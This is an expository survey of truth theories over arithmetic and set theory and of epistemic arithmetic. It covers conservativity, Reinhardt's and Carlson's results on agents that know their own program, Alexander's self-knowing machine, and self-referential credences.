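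The same replacement shows how weak the theory is. It makes every sentence outside a finite list untrue, so the theory can't prove that for every sentence, at least one of the sentence and its negation is true. Tarski considered the biconditionals too weak for this reason. They prove, for each individual conjunction, that it is true if both its parts are, but they don't prove the general statement that every conjunction is true if both its parts are.

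### Compositional truth

We can add the missing generalizations as axioms. Compositional truth, or CT⁻, is PA with six axioms, each of them a single sentence about all object-level sentences:

- An equation between two numerals is true if and only if they stand for the same number.
- A negation is true if and only if the negated sentence is not.
- A conjunction is true if and only if both parts are.
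- A disjunction is true if and only if at least one part is.
- A sentence "for all x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n.
- A sentence "for some x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for some number n.

The minus sign means that the induction scheme does not cover formulas containing True. CT⁻ proves every Tarski biconditional, because any particular sentence has finitely many parts and we can apply the axioms to them one by one.

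CT⁻ is also conservative over PA, but this is much harder to prove. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved it for a slightly different theory in 1981, and Ali Enayat and Albert Visser later found a simpler argument. In *Strong and Weak Truth Principles*, Wcisło and Łełyk credit Graham Leigh with the first proof for CT⁻ itself. Leigh's *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) works on proofs instead of models.

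The 1981 argument uses recursively saturated models. Take a list of conditions on x that a program could generate, and suppose that for any finite number of these conditions, some element of the model meets them all. In a recursively saturated model, a single element then meets the whole list. Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan showed that every countable recursively saturated model of PA can be expanded with a truth predicate. Now suppose PA doesn't prove ψ. Then PA plus ¬ψ is consistent, and every consistent theory of this kind has a countable recursively saturated model. Adding a truth predicate to that model leaves ψ false, so CT⁻ doesn't prove ψ either.

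The new axioms do little to shorten proofs. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło, 2019) gives a polynomial-time procedure that turns any CT⁻ proof of an arithmetical sentence into a PA proof. If we add the axiom that all of PA's induction axioms are true, the theory is still conservative, but some proofs become shorter by more than an exponential factor. An agent with limited time could therefore benefit greatly from a conservative extension, by finding theorems whose proofs in PA are too long to write down.

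### Models without a truth predicate

The 1981 argument expands one suitable model for each sentence that PA can't prove, but some models of PA have no truth predicate that satisfies CT⁻. Compositional truth is therefore conservative in the proof form but not in the model form.

We can construct such a model by taking a model of PA in which "PA is inconsistent" is true and keeping only the elements that some formula singles out, such as the least code of a proof of 0 = 1. These elements also form a model of PA, and it is nonstandard, meaning that it contains elements greater than every ordinary number. Each formula φ gives a condition, "x is not the element that φ singles out". Infinitely many elements meet any finite set of these conditions, but no element meets them all, so the model is not recursively saturated. By a theorem of Lachlan, which *Local collection scheme and end-extensions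 of models of compositional truth* (2020) also uses, every nonstandard model with a truth predicate for CT⁻ is recursively saturated, so this model cannot have one.

The reason is easier to see if induction covers formulas containing True. Let c be a nonstandard element of the model. Induction on k shows that, for every k up to c, some element is greater than every element that a formula with code below k singles out. Let b be such an element for k = c. Every ordinary formula has a code below c, and one of these formulas singles out b, so b would be greater than itself.

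The natural numbers are easy to handle because we can interpret True as ordinary truth. Nonstandard models are more difficult because they contain objects that satisfy the formula "x codes a sentence" but don't correspond to any sentence anyone could write. One such object codes a disjunction "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or …" with a nonstandard number of parts. In some models of CT⁻, this disjunction is true even though none of its parts is.

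### How induction proves that PA is consistent

Let CT be CT⁻ with induction for all formulas, including those that contain True. CT is not conservative, because it proves Con(PA). Wcisło and Łełyk describe the proof, which has four steps.

1. Every axiom of PA is true. Take any formula φ(x). Since induction covers True, CT has the axiom that if φ(0) is true, and φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is, then φ(n) is true for every n. The compositional axioms turn this into the statement that PA's induction axiom for φ is true. The argument is the same for every φ, so CT proves it for all of them at once. PA's other axioms are finite in number.
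2. The rules of inference preserve truth. For example, if φ → ψ and φ are both true, then so is ψ.
3. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof in PA is true. So every theorem of PA is true.
4. The equation 0 = 1 is not true, so it is not a theorem of PA.

Step 3's conclusion is global reflection for PA. In CT⁻, we can apply step 2 any fixed number of times, but we can't prove that truth is preserved in proofs of every length. In a nonstandard model, a "proof" with a nonstandard number of lines could start from true axioms and end with an untrue line without having a first untrue line. Induction for formulas that contain True rules this out.

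The argument needs very little induction. Let CT₀ be CT⁻ with induction only for bounded formulas, in which every quantifier has a limit, as in "for all x below t". Kotlarski published a proof in 1986 that CT₀ yields global reflection, but Richard Heck and Visser later found a gap in it. Repairing the proof looked so hopeless that many logicians, including Wcisło and Łełyk, tried to prove that CT₀ is conservative. Wcisło and Łełyk instead proved that it is not conservative in *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017), and a direct repair of Kotlarski's argument followed.

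Some principles that don't mention induction have the same effect. Enayat and Fedor Pakhomov proved in *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018) that adding disjunctive correctness is enough. This is the principle that a disjunction of any finite length is true if and only if one of its parts is. *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (2021) shows that only one direction of this principle has the effect.

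| Principle added to CT⁻ | New theorems about numbers? |
|---|---|
| All axioms of PA are true. | no |
| If one part of a disjunction is true, so is the disjunction, whatever its length. | no |
| If a disjunction is true, so is one of its parts, whatever its length. | yes |
| All laws of first-order logic are true. | yes |
| Whatever follows from truths by propositional logic is true. | yes |
| All theorems of PA are true. | yes |
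| Induction holds for bounded formulas that contain True. | yes |

The five principles marked "yes" are equivalent over CT⁻. With any one of them, CT⁻ proves exactly the arithmetical theorems provable from PA by adding uniform reflection any finite number of times, and CT proves still more. Nobody has found a natural extension of CT⁻ that proves more arithmetic than PA but less than CT⁻ with one of these principles, although it is easy to construct an artificial one, for example by adding the axiom that Con(PA) is true.

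According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wcisło showed in 2025 that CT⁻ is still conservative if we add the collection scheme for all formulas that contain True, together with the axiom that all of PA's induction axioms are true. Under the collection scheme, if every x below some number a has a y with a certain property, then there is a single bound below which each x has such a y. Extending induction to formulas that contain True, by contrast, makes the theory non-conservative.

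### From truth to belief

An introspective agent also has a new predicate, and it matters whether its induction scheme covers that predicate. But as *Conservativeness of PAV* (2013) points out, adding a predicate is conservative if its only axioms are new instances of induction. We can make the predicate true of nothing, and the new induction axioms then follow from the old ones. Adding an agent that "knows everything" is also conservative, because we can define its K as "x = x". Epistemic arithmetic is conservative too, even though its induction scheme covers K.

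Now let the agent's theory be PA with K and three axioms, each a single sentence:

- The agent believes every axiom of PA and of logic.
- Whenever the agent believes a conditional and its "if" part, it believes the "then" part.
- The agent does not believe 0 = 1.

If induction covers K, we can repeat step 3. Using a proof system whose only rule is modus ponens, we can show by induction on the number of lines that the agent believes every line of every proof in PA. It doesn't believe 0 = 1, so 0 = 1 is not a theorem of PA, and the enlarged theory proves Con(PA). This argument doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be true. If induction doesn't cover K, the argument stops where it did for CT⁻.

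The argument also fails if we replace the first two axioms with schemes that give a separate axiom for each object-level sentence. Each proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so we can replace K with truth restricted to the sentences they mention, as we did for the Tarski biconditionals. The extension is therefore conservative even with full induction and factivity. So the agent gains Con(PA) from generalizations about all its beliefs and the ability to reason about them by induction. By the argument from separate vocabularies, this gain concerns only numbers and can't help the robot find the striped block.

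We can't carry over every result about truth in this way, because belief satisfies only part of the compositional axioms.

| Form of sentence | Truth | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true. | The agent may believe neither. |
| Conjunction | It is true if and only if both parts are. | The same holds, given closure and knowledge of logic. |
| Disjunction | If it is true, so is one of its parts. | The agent may believe "p or q" without believing either. |
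| "For all" | If every instance is true, so is the generalization. | The agent may believe each instance but not the generalization. |
| "For some" | If it is true, so is some instance. | The agent may believe that something is on the white block without believing of anything in particular that it is. |

CT could prove that PA's induction axioms are true because it can go from the truth of all the instances of a generalization to the truth of the generalization itself. An agent's beliefs needn't satisfy the corresponding principle, so we had to assume that the agent believes those axioms. The axiom about disjunctions is an even worse model for belief. Every conservative extension of CT⁻ has a model in which some disjunction is true although none of its disjuncts is. This is a defect in a theory of truth, but it is normal for a robot to believe that the block is either on the floor or on the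 white block without believing either disjunct.

### Truth that applies to itself

Introspective agents have beliefs about their beliefs, so the closest comparison is with truth predicates that apply to sentences containing True. Vann McGee showed in 1992 why we can't accept the biconditional True(φ) ↔ φ for all such sentences except those that cause contradictions. Let p be any sentence the theory leaves open, such as "the striped block is on the floor". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence σ that is equivalent to "True(σ) if and only if p". If we add the biconditional for σ, we can replace True(σ) with σ, so σ is equivalent to "σ if and only if p". If σ is true, p follows. If σ is false, then "σ if and only if p" is false, so p is true in this case too. The biconditional for σ therefore implies p.

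This biconditional is consistent with the theory and equivalent to a claim about the block, although it looks like part of the definition of truth. A similar biconditional would place the block elsewhere. The same construction works with K, so one can't tell just from the form of an axiom about beliefs whether it is harmless.

A safer choice is to allow the biconditionals only for sentences in which True stands under an even number of negations. Bolander's work on a similar restriction for K did not settle whether it yields new theorems about numbers. For truth, Volker Halbach proved in 2009 that the restricted biconditionals can yield a great many. If they also cover formulas with free variables, and induction covers True, the theory proves exactly the same theorems of arithmetic as the Kripke-Feferman theory.

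The Kripke-Feferman theory (KF) and the Friedman-Sheard theory (FS) are two well-known compositional theories of self-applicable truth. Ideally, such a theory would include two axioms: that "φ is true" is true if and only if φ is, and that ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not. The liar sentence makes these axioms inconsistent with each other, so each theory omits one of them.

KF keeps the first axiom and replaces the second with separate axioms for each kind of negated sentence. For example, ¬(φ ∧ ψ) is true if and only if ¬φ or ¬ψ is. KF proves that either the liar sentence and its negation are both true or neither is. If neither is, truth is more like belief, since an agent can believe neither a sentence nor its negation. But KF's truth still distributes over disjunction, meaning that a disjunction is true only if one of its parts is. Truth in Andrea Cantini's theory VF doesn't have this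 property, so "the liar sentence or its negation" is true although neither part is. With induction for True, VF proves much more arithmetic than KF, so dropping the axioms that belief violates doesn't necessarily make a theory weaker.

FS keeps the axiom for negation and replaces the other one with two rules: from φ infer True(φ), and from True(φ) infer φ. All its theorems about numbers are true, but its theorems about truth are ω-inconsistent. That is, for some formula φ(x), FS proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but also proves that some number doesn't satisfy φ(x). An ω-inconsistent theory can still be consistent because a proof can use only finitely many of these instances.

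This follows from a theorem McGee proved in 1985. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ equivalent to "at least one sentence in the sequence δ, True(δ), True(True(δ)), … is not true". Suppose δ is false. Then every sentence in the sequence is true. Each sentence after the first is the statement that the one before it is true, so by the axiom for "for all", the sentence "every sentence in the sequence is true" is true. That sentence is equivalent to ¬δ, so ¬δ is true. But δ is also true, as the first sentence in the sequence, and this contradicts the axiom for negation. FS therefore proves δ. By the first rule it also proves True(δ), True(True(δ)) and so on. So FS proves of each sentence in the sequence that it is true, but it also proves, through δ, that at least one of them is not.

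The argument uses only some of the properties of truth, so it also works for a belief predicate K with necessitation, closure and no contradictory beliefs, provided that an agent who believes every instance of a generalization believes the generalization. So an agent that believes everything its theory proves, and is ideally rational in these ways, has an ω-inconsistent theory of its own beliefs.

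Enayat and colleagues show that, without induction for True, KF and FS are both conservative over PA, meaning that they prove nothing new about numbers. Yet the natural numbers can't be expanded to a model of FS, because for some formula φ(x), every number would have to satisfy φ(x) and one would have to fail to. So a theory can be conservative over PA even if no truth predicate on the natural numbers satisfies it.

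### Whether truth should be conservative

Deflationists hold that truth has no substantial nature and that we need the word "true" mainly to generalize, as in "Everything the witness said is true." Leon Horsten in 1995, and then Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland a few years later, argued that a deflationist's theory of truth should be conservative, since a notion without content of its own shouldn't let us prove anything new about numbers. Ketland's *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena* argues that an adequate theory should also prove that every theorem of PA is true. No theory can meet both demands. Ketland's *Reflective Adequacy and Conservativeness* (2013) restates the argument for compositional truth with full induction, which proves Con(PA).

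Hartry Field replied in 1999 that compositional truth is conservative until we extend induction, and that induction has to do with the natural numbers, not with truth. If using the word "true" teaches us more about numbers, it does so by letting us state a stronger theory of them. He added that "there is nothing very special about truth here", because other new notions can also lead to new theorems through induction.

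Heck, in *The Logical Strength of Compositional Principles*, considers this misleading. The Tarski biconditionals already give us a notion that arithmetic can't define, and they are still conservative with full induction. The new theorems require the compositional axioms as well as induction. Field can blame induction for them, while Shapiro blames the compositional axioms, because he thinks we are committed to induction for any well-defined predicate we understand. Heck argues that the two sides are not in the same position, because over most theories other than PA, compositional truth is stronger than the theory it extends even without extra induction, in the sense that the original theory can't prove the new axioms under any reinterpretation of the new vocabulary. The biconditionals are almost never stronger in this sense, even with induction.

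Neil Tennant replied in 2002 by deriving the Gödel sentence for PA from a reflection principle that doesn't contain the word "true", and suggested that a deflationist could simply accept the principle. Franzen (2005) objected that everyone already knew this derivation, and that the real issue was how to justify reflection without appealing to truth. Tennant (2005), in *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, answered that reflection principles may be axioms that simply become evident, and asked whether we need such a justification to assert them. This might save deflationism, but the agent's trust in PA is still a further assumption.

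### Set theory

Arithmetic may not be the best place to test these arguments. *Deflationism beyond arithmetic* (Fujimoto 2019) argues that set theory suits them better, and that deflationists can defend themselves better there. Recent results by Enayat show how much set theory differs from arithmetic.

Enayat (2025), in *The Mostowski Bridge*, examines a construction that Andrzej Mostowski published in 1950. Gödel-Bernays class theory, or GB, extends the standard set theory ZF with classes, collections that may be too large to be sets. GB can define a predicate for which it proves every Tarski biconditional about sets. Yet GB is conservative over ZF, so it can't prove that ZF is consistent. Enayat attributes this to a lack of induction, without which GB can't prove that all theorems of ZF are true.

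With a primitive truth predicate, however, a theory can be conservative even when induction covers the predicate. Two of ZF's main axiom schemes are separation, by which the members of a set that satisfy a formula form a set, and collection, a counterpart of the arithmetical scheme. Suppose we add compositional truth to ZF and extend separation, but not collection, to formulas containing True. Induction on the natural numbers then also covers True, and the theory proves that whatever follows logically from truths is true. Enayat (2026), in *Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory*, notes that the theory is still conservative over ZF.

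Over PA, the same closure under logic yields Con(PA). If φ(0) is true and φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is, then we can derive φ(a) for any number a by applying modus ponens a times. So closure under logic implies that PA's induction axioms are true. The axioms of ZF can't be derived this way. The theory with separation proves that logical inference preserves truth, but it can't prove that all of ZF's axioms are true. Adding the statement that they are true, without extending separation, is also conservative. If we add the statement and extend separation, the theory proves that ZF is consistent.

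Enayat's 2026 paper also proves that compositional truth over ZF is conservative if collection, rather than separation, covers True. So the theory is conservative if either scheme alone covers True, but not if both do, because it then proves that ZF has models and is therefore consistent. A deflationist working in set theory can let induction cover True, as Shapiro demands, without proving anything new about sets.

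## An agent that knows its own program

A robot arrives at its beliefs by running a program. Suppose we number all programs, let Wₑ be the set of numbers that program e lists, and let φ ∈ Wₑ be short for the arithmetical sentence that the code of φ is in that set. If the robot runs program e, then

Kφ ↔ φ ∈ Wₑ

is true for every sentence φ, including those that contain K. We can call these the code axioms. An agent that defines K as provability in its own theory accepts axioms of this kind, but it can't prove that what it knows is true. The question now is whether an agent can keep K as a separate symbol, with the usual introspection axioms, and also know e.

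### From Gödel to Reinhardt

Philosophers came to this question by asking whether the human mind is a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, starts with Gödel's 1951 lecture. If a mathematician sees with certainty that all the axioms of a theory are correct, the mathematician also sees that the theory is consistent. The theory can't prove this, so it doesn't contain everything the mathematician knows. Gödel concluded that if some program lists everything a mathematician can know, nobody can know with mathematical certainty that everything it lists is correct. He did not rule out such a program, but if one exists, the mind is a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning."

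In 1961 John Lucas drew the stronger conclusion that the mind is not a machine. He argued that we can see that the Gödel sentence of any proposed machine model of the mind is true, although the machine can't prove it. But we can see this only if we know that the machine is consistent. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that each of us might still be a machine but unable to find out which one. Koellner also finds an oversight in Lucas's argument and in Roger Penrose's 1989 argument, and adds that Gödel had anticipated the problem.

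In the 1980s William Reinhardt made these claims precise in epistemic arithmetic (EA), which adds the operator K to PA. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) sets out the three theses Reinhardt distinguished.

| Thesis | Form | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∃e (K = Wₑ) | Some program lists exactly what the agent knows. |
| Strong | K∃e (K = Wₑ) | The agent knows that some program does. |
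| Super-strong | ∃eK (K = Wₑ) | The agent knows of a particular program that it does. |

The strong and super-strong theses differ only in the order of K and ∃e. The difference is like that between knowing that some key on a ring opens the door and knowing which key does.

EA can't express K = Wₑ in a single sentence, because K is an operator and can't attach to a variable that ranges over sentences. Reinhardt therefore used schemes with one axiom for each formula φ(x). The strong thesis becomes

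K∃e∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ).

If φ(x) means "program x runs forever", the agent knows that some program lists exactly the programs that the agent knows run forever. In the super-strong version, known as Reinhardt's schema, ∃e comes before the first K. An agent that knows its own program satisfies this schema, since it can work out from that program how to list exactly the numbers x for which it knows φ(x).

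### Why the agent can't know which program it is

Reinhardt proved that his schema is inconsistent with EA. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* gives a short proof of a version that uses the code axioms. EA has no knower sentence, because K is an operator. But x ∈ Wₑ is an ordinary arithmetical formula, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ equivalent to "program e does not list δ".

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
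|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ↔ δ ∉ Wₑ | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Kδ ↔ δ ∈ Wₑ | Code axiom |
| 3 | Kδ ↔ ¬δ | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Kδ → δ | Factivity |
| 5 | δ | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Kδ | The agent knows lines 1, 2 and 4, so it can infer δ too. |
| 7 | ¬δ | Lines 3 and 6 |

Line 5 follows because if δ were false, the agent would know δ by line 3, and δ would then be true by line 4. Line 7 contradicts line 5.

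The code axiom turns δ into a knower sentence, so keeping K as an operator no longer protects the agent from contradiction. As before, the contradiction arises only when the agent repeats the argument itself, which requires it to know both its program and an instance of factivity (line 6). Reinhardt's assumptions included known factivity only implicitly, as part of a general rule about what the agent knows.

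### Knowing that one is some program

Reinhardt conjectured that the strong thesis is consistent with EA, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Let S be EA plus the strong thesis, and consider an agent that knows exactly the theorems of S. Some program lists these theorems, so the agent is a machine. We have to show that all the axioms of S are true of this agent.

Factivity is the hard case, because it is true of this agent if every theorem of S is true, and we would normally prove that by showing that the axioms of S are true. Factivity is one of those axioms, so the usual proof would be circular. Even the instance K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is true only if S is consistent.

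Without the strong thesis, we can use a shortcut that *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* adapts from Shapiro and Carlson for a simple version of EA. We define Kφ to be true if the theory proves φ and φ is true. This isn't circular, because φ is shorter than Kφ. Factivity holds by definition, and the other axioms are easy to check. So all the theorems are true, and requiring φ to be true excludes none of them. The agent therefore knows exactly the theorems, including that its knowledge is true. With the strong thesis, we would first have to show that a program can list the sentences that are both provable and true, and we can't yet assume that these are the same as the provable ones.

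*Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2018) outlines how Carlson solved the problem by replacing K with many operators K^α, one for each ordinal α up to a certain limit. We can read K^α φ as "the agent knows φ by time α". K^α φ is true if φ follows from axioms that mention only times before α. Positive introspection becomes K^α φ → K^β K^α φ, where β is later than α, so the agent needs time to notice what it knows. Factivity becomes K^α φ → φ, which we can now prove by induction on α. Whatever the agent knows by time α follows from axioms about earlier times, which we have already shown to be true at earlier steps of the induction.

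The remaining task is to remove the times. Carlson showed that knowledge "collapses" at the multiples of the ordinal ε₀. If φ mentions only times before ε₀, the agent knows φ by time ε₀ if and only if it knows φ by time ε₀·2, and similarly for later multiples. Suppose a proof of φ uses axioms that mention times from ε₀ onward. The proof is finite, so it mentions only finitely many times. Carlson's earlier work on the structure of the ordinals shows that we can replace the late times with ones before ε₀ while preserving the relevant relations among all the times in the proof. The axioms are still axioms after this change, and φ stays the same, so the agent can find the new proof of φ by time ε₀. Because of this collapse, we can use multiples of ε₀ as the times and then erase them without changing which sentences are true.

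Alexander found a more elementary proof of a weaker result, in which the collapse happens at multiples of ω. The agent in this result has no positive introspection and knows only in some cases that its knowledge is closed under modus ponens, but it still knows that its knowledge is true and that it is some program.

Carlson's theorem doesn't show that the strong thesis is conservative over PA. The agent's theory is true of the ordinary natural numbers, so every theorem of arithmetic it proves is true, but it might prove some that PA doesn't. The deletion argument doesn't show conservativity either, because deleting the Ks turns the strong thesis into the claim that for every formula φ(x), some program lists exactly the numbers that satisfy φ(x). This claim is false when φ(x) is "program x runs forever".

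Koellner concludes from the work of Reinhardt and Carlson that the axioms of EA, even with Tarski's axioms for truth added, are too weak to prove that the mind is not a machine. Since these axioms seem to cover everything that Lucas and Penrose assumed in their early arguments, those arguments can't succeed.

### Axioms the agent knows and axioms true of it

Carlson's agent knows that its knowledge is true, a property called factivity, but it doesn't know which program it is. To construct an agent that knows its program, we have to prevent it from knowing factivity, even though factivity is true of it. EA doesn't allow this, because necessitation makes every theorem known, including the factivity axiom.

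Alexander divides the axioms into global ones, which the agent knows, and local ones, which are true but which the agent may not know. The restricted rule of necessitation lets us infer Kφ from φ only if the proof of φ uses no local axioms. The usual justification for necessitation is that the agent can follow our proof, which it can do only if it has our premises.

For example, suppose we want to describe a student who knows PA and its consequences but nothing else about numbers. We know that PA is consistent, and that the student doesn't know this, so we add both Con(PA) and ¬K Con(PA). With unrestricted necessitation, the first axiom gives K Con(PA), which contradicts the second. If both axioms are local, the theory is consistent.

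The same distinction blocks Montague's version of the knower paradox, in which K is a predicate. Alexander proves that, as long as factivity is local, PA is consistent with an agent whose knowledge is always true and who knows the axioms for closure and positive introspection. The agent can't reproduce our proof that it doesn't know the knower sentence.

Making factivity local doesn't resolve every paradox. In one formal version of the surprise exam, the students reach a contradiction even without factivity. Alexander restores consistency by also changing what the students know about the surprise. They know only that either the exam will surprise them or they believe a contradiction. We know that they don't believe a contradiction, so for us this amounts to the original announcement, but the students can't rule out that they do.

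### Building the machine

Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, uses these ideas to construct a truthful machine that knows which program it is. The construction depends on Kleene's recursion theorem, the counterpart for programs of the diagonal lemma. For any computable function f from program numbers to program numbers, there is a program n such that programs n and f(n) list the same numbers.

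The construction has five steps.

1. For each number n, let Sₙ be a theory with the laws of logic, PA (including induction for formulas that contain K), closure, positive introspection, and the code axioms for program n. For every axiom φ, Kφ is also an axiom. Factivity is not included.
2. There is a mechanical test for the axioms of Sₙ, so some program lists all its theorems. We can compute the number of this program from n, and we call it f(n).
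3. By the recursion theorem, there is a number n such that program n lists exactly the theorems of Sₙ. We fix this n.
4. Let the agent know exactly the theorems of Sₙ. The code axioms are then true of it, because of how we chose n. The other axioms are also true. For instance, closure is true because the theorems of Sₙ are closed under modus ponens.
5. Since all the axioms of Sₙ are true, so are its theorems. These are exactly what the agent knows, so factivity is true.

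For most numbers n, an agent that knew only the theorems of Sₙ would be wrong about its own program, but the recursion theorem gives us an n for which it is right. Step 5 avoids the circularity in Carlson's problem because factivity is not one of the axioms we have to check. To check the code axioms, we only need to know what program n lists, not whether everything it lists is true.

This machine knows which program it is and knows only truths, but by Reinhardt's theorem it can't also know that it knows only truths. Adding factivity to its axioms doesn't fix this, because its theorems would change and program n would no longer list everything it knows. If we used the recursion theorem to find a new program that matched the larger theory, that theory would be inconsistent by Reinhardt's proof.

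Those who think that any knower can know factivity might say that such a machine has only beliefs. Alexander replies that calling it a "believing machine" would suggest that it might be wrong, whereas we have proved that it isn't. A mathematician might likewise be convinced on empirical grounds that mathematics is sound, without being able to prove this mathematically. Our proof gives us a good reason to accept the machine's theorems. But the machine can't use that proof, and as far as it can prove, its own program might list 0 = 1. Whether the machine has knowledge despite this depends on whether a knower must be able to rule out such errors.

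### What the program number adds

The code axioms alone don't let the agent prove anything new about numbers, because they can serve as a definition of K, just as Prov did. This works even if φ contains K, because *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* treats each Kφ as a new simple statement, and whether φ ∈ Wₑ depends only on the code of φ.

Factivity alone is conservative too. But if we have both, we can reason as follows:

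- By factivity, if the agent knows 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. So the agent doesn't know 0 = 1.
- By the code axiom, program e therefore never lists 0 = 1.

The conclusion is an object-level sentence about numbers. If program e stops at once without listing anything, PA can already prove it. But PA can't prove the conclusion for the machine that knows its own program, because the machine's theory Sₙ contains PA and, by Gödel's second theorem, can't prove that program n never lists 0 = 1. More generally, the code axioms turn factivity into the scheme "if program n lists φ, then φ", which is proof-theoretic reflection for the machine's theory.

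As in the brother argument, two individually harmless premises together imply a new fact. Here, however, only an outside observer can consistently accept both premises, the code axioms and factivity, and so learn that the machine will never list a contradiction. The machine knows the code axioms but not factivity, so it can't draw this conclusion.

The machine's knowledge of its program is conservative over PA if we construct program n in the usual way. If we replace each Kφ in the axioms of Sₙ with φ ∈ Wₙ, the code axioms become trivial, and PA can prove the others much as it proves closure and positive introspection for Prov.

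If a program is oddly written, even assuming closure can let us prove something new. Suppose a program lists the theorems of PA but also tests each number for some property P. If it ever finds a number without P, it lists 0 = 1 and stops. It is also written never to list 0 = 2. If every number has P, the program lists exactly the theorems of PA, so closure is true. The program lists "if 0 = 1, then 0 = 2", so by closure, if it lists 0 = 1, it also lists 0 = 2. But PA can prove that the program never lists 0 = 2. It therefore never lists 0 = 1, which means that every number has P. PA may be unable to prove this on its own, but as with the odd descriptions of PA's axioms, we weren't justified in assuming closure unless we already knew that every number has P.

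An observer can also use the code axioms and factivity to learn about blocks. Suppose the robot has seen the striped block on the floor, and its program lists On(striped, floor). The observer can run the program, find this sentence on the list, infer that the robot knows it, and conclude by factivity that the block is on the floor. The observer has learned something about the world, but only because the robot already knew it. If the robot runs a copy of its own program, it finds only sentences it already knows or would have reached anyway.

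### Agents that know one another's programs

If an observer can accept both premises about a machine, so can another machine. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) studies infinite families of theories that contain axioms about one another, and we can again think of these theories as agents. In the simplest case, we number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on. There is a family of truthful agents in which each agent knows every agent's program, including its own, and knows that all lower-numbered agents are truthful. For example, agent 5 knows that agents 0 to 4 know only truths, but it doesn't know this about itself or about agent 6.

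The proof again uses the recursion theorem, this time to find a single program that lists what all the agents know. We then go through the agents in order, starting with agent 0, and show that each is truthful. When we reach agent 5, for example, we have already shown that agents 0 to 4 are truthful, so agent 5's axioms saying so are true.

In a second kind of family, each agent also knows that it is truthful. Each agent then knows the programs of only the lower-numbered agents, but it knows that every agent, including itself, has some program. This combines Carlson's result with the first kind of family, and the proof needs a version of Carlson's method with times.

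In both families, an agent that knows another agent's program and knows that agent is truthful can prove that the other will never list 0 = 1. Agent 1 can prove this about agent 0, agent 2 about agent 1, and so on, much as each theory in Turing's progressions proves that the one before it is consistent.

The agents can't all trust one another. Suppose Ann and Bob each know both programs and know that the other is truthful. Ann can run Bob's program and find that he knows "if Ann knows 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since she trusts Bob, she concludes that she doesn't know 0 = 1, and hence that her program never lists it. By Gödel's second theorem, she can prove this only if her theory is inconsistent, in which case Bob was wrong to trust her.

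Alexander's construction requires the order of trust to be well-founded, meaning that there is no infinite chain in which each agent trusts the next, but the order doesn't have to be the usual order of the numbers. If the agents can also reason about ordinals, using numbers as notations for them, well-foundedness is unavoidable. Suppose Ann knows Bob's program and knows that every number he recognizes as a notation for an ordinal really is one. She can then write a program that lists all his notations, and use it to construct a notation for an ordinal greater than any he recognizes. Each agent in a chain of such trust therefore recognizes larger ordinals than the next, so an infinite chain would give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. This also gives another proof that an agent can't know both its own program and its own truthfulness, since it would have to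 recognize larger ordinals than it does.

Without axioms about ordinals, some infinite chains are possible. Alexander proves indirectly, without giving an example, that the construction works for at least one order that is not well-founded. If it worked only for well-founded orders, we could use it to define well-foundedness in the language of arithmetic with a truth predicate, but no such definition exists. No program can generate an infinite chain of trust in an order that is not well-founded, because if each theory in a computable sequence proves the next one consistent, the theories can't all be consistent. So designers of self-modifying agents can't use this result to build an endless line of trusted successors.

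## Degrees of belief about one's own degrees of belief

The agents so far either believe a sentence or don't, but belief can also come in degrees, as when someone is fairly sure that a key is in a drawer. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, which is a number between 0 and 1. An ideal agent's credences obey the laws of probability. We can replace K with a function symbol P, so that P(φ) = 0.7 means that the agent has credence 0.7 in φ. P applies to names of sentences, including sentences that contain P, so the agent can have credences about its own credences. The probabilistic counterpart of a conservative extension leaves the probability of every object-level sentence unchanged.

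When an agent learns ψ, it replaces P(φ) with the conditional probability P(φ | ψ), which is P(φ and ψ) divided by P(ψ). If the agent was already certain of ψ, then P(ψ) is 1 and P(φ and ψ) equals P(φ), so its credence in φ doesn't change. An agent that is certain of its own credences therefore learns nothing from "My credence that the key is in the drawer is 0.5."

In 1980 Clark Glymour used the same fact to object to probabilistic theories of evidence, since it seems to imply that evidence we already know can't support a theory. Nathan (2008), in *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief*, replies that the evidence had its effect when the agent first accepted it, and that accepting it again is redundant.

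### A feeling of recognition

An agent that is uncertain about its own internal state is in a different position. Suppose it has credence 0.5 that the key is in the drawer. When it looks at the drawer, it gets a feeling of recognition with probability 0.9 if the key is there and 0.2 if it isn't.

| Key in the drawer? | Feeling? | Probability before | Probability after noticing the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
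| yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.82 |
| yes | no | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.18 |
| no | no | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0 |

Noticing the feeling excludes the second and fourth cases. The other two have a total probability of 0.55, and the one in which the key is in the drawer has a probability of 0.45, so the agent's new credence is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the agent notices no such feeling, its credence falls to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. It can't predict which way its credence will move, since the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 again.

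The numbers 0.9 and 0.2 serve as a bridge premise. If they were equal, the agent would learn nothing about the key from the feeling. If the first were 1, the absence of the feeling would prove that the key is elsewhere, as in Moore's argument about the older brother.

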